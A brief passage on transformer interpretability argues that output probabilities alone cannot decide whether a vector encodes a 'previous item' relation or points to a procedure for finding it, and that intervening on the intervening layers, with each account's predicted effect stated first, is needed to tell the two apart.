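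If two accounts predict the same probabilities for every query, a transformer's outputs can't show which is correct. This may be true of the claim that a vector encodes the relation "previous item" and the claim that it points to a procedure for finding the previous item. To tell them apart, researchers would have to change the layers between the vector and the output, having first specified what effect each account predicts.
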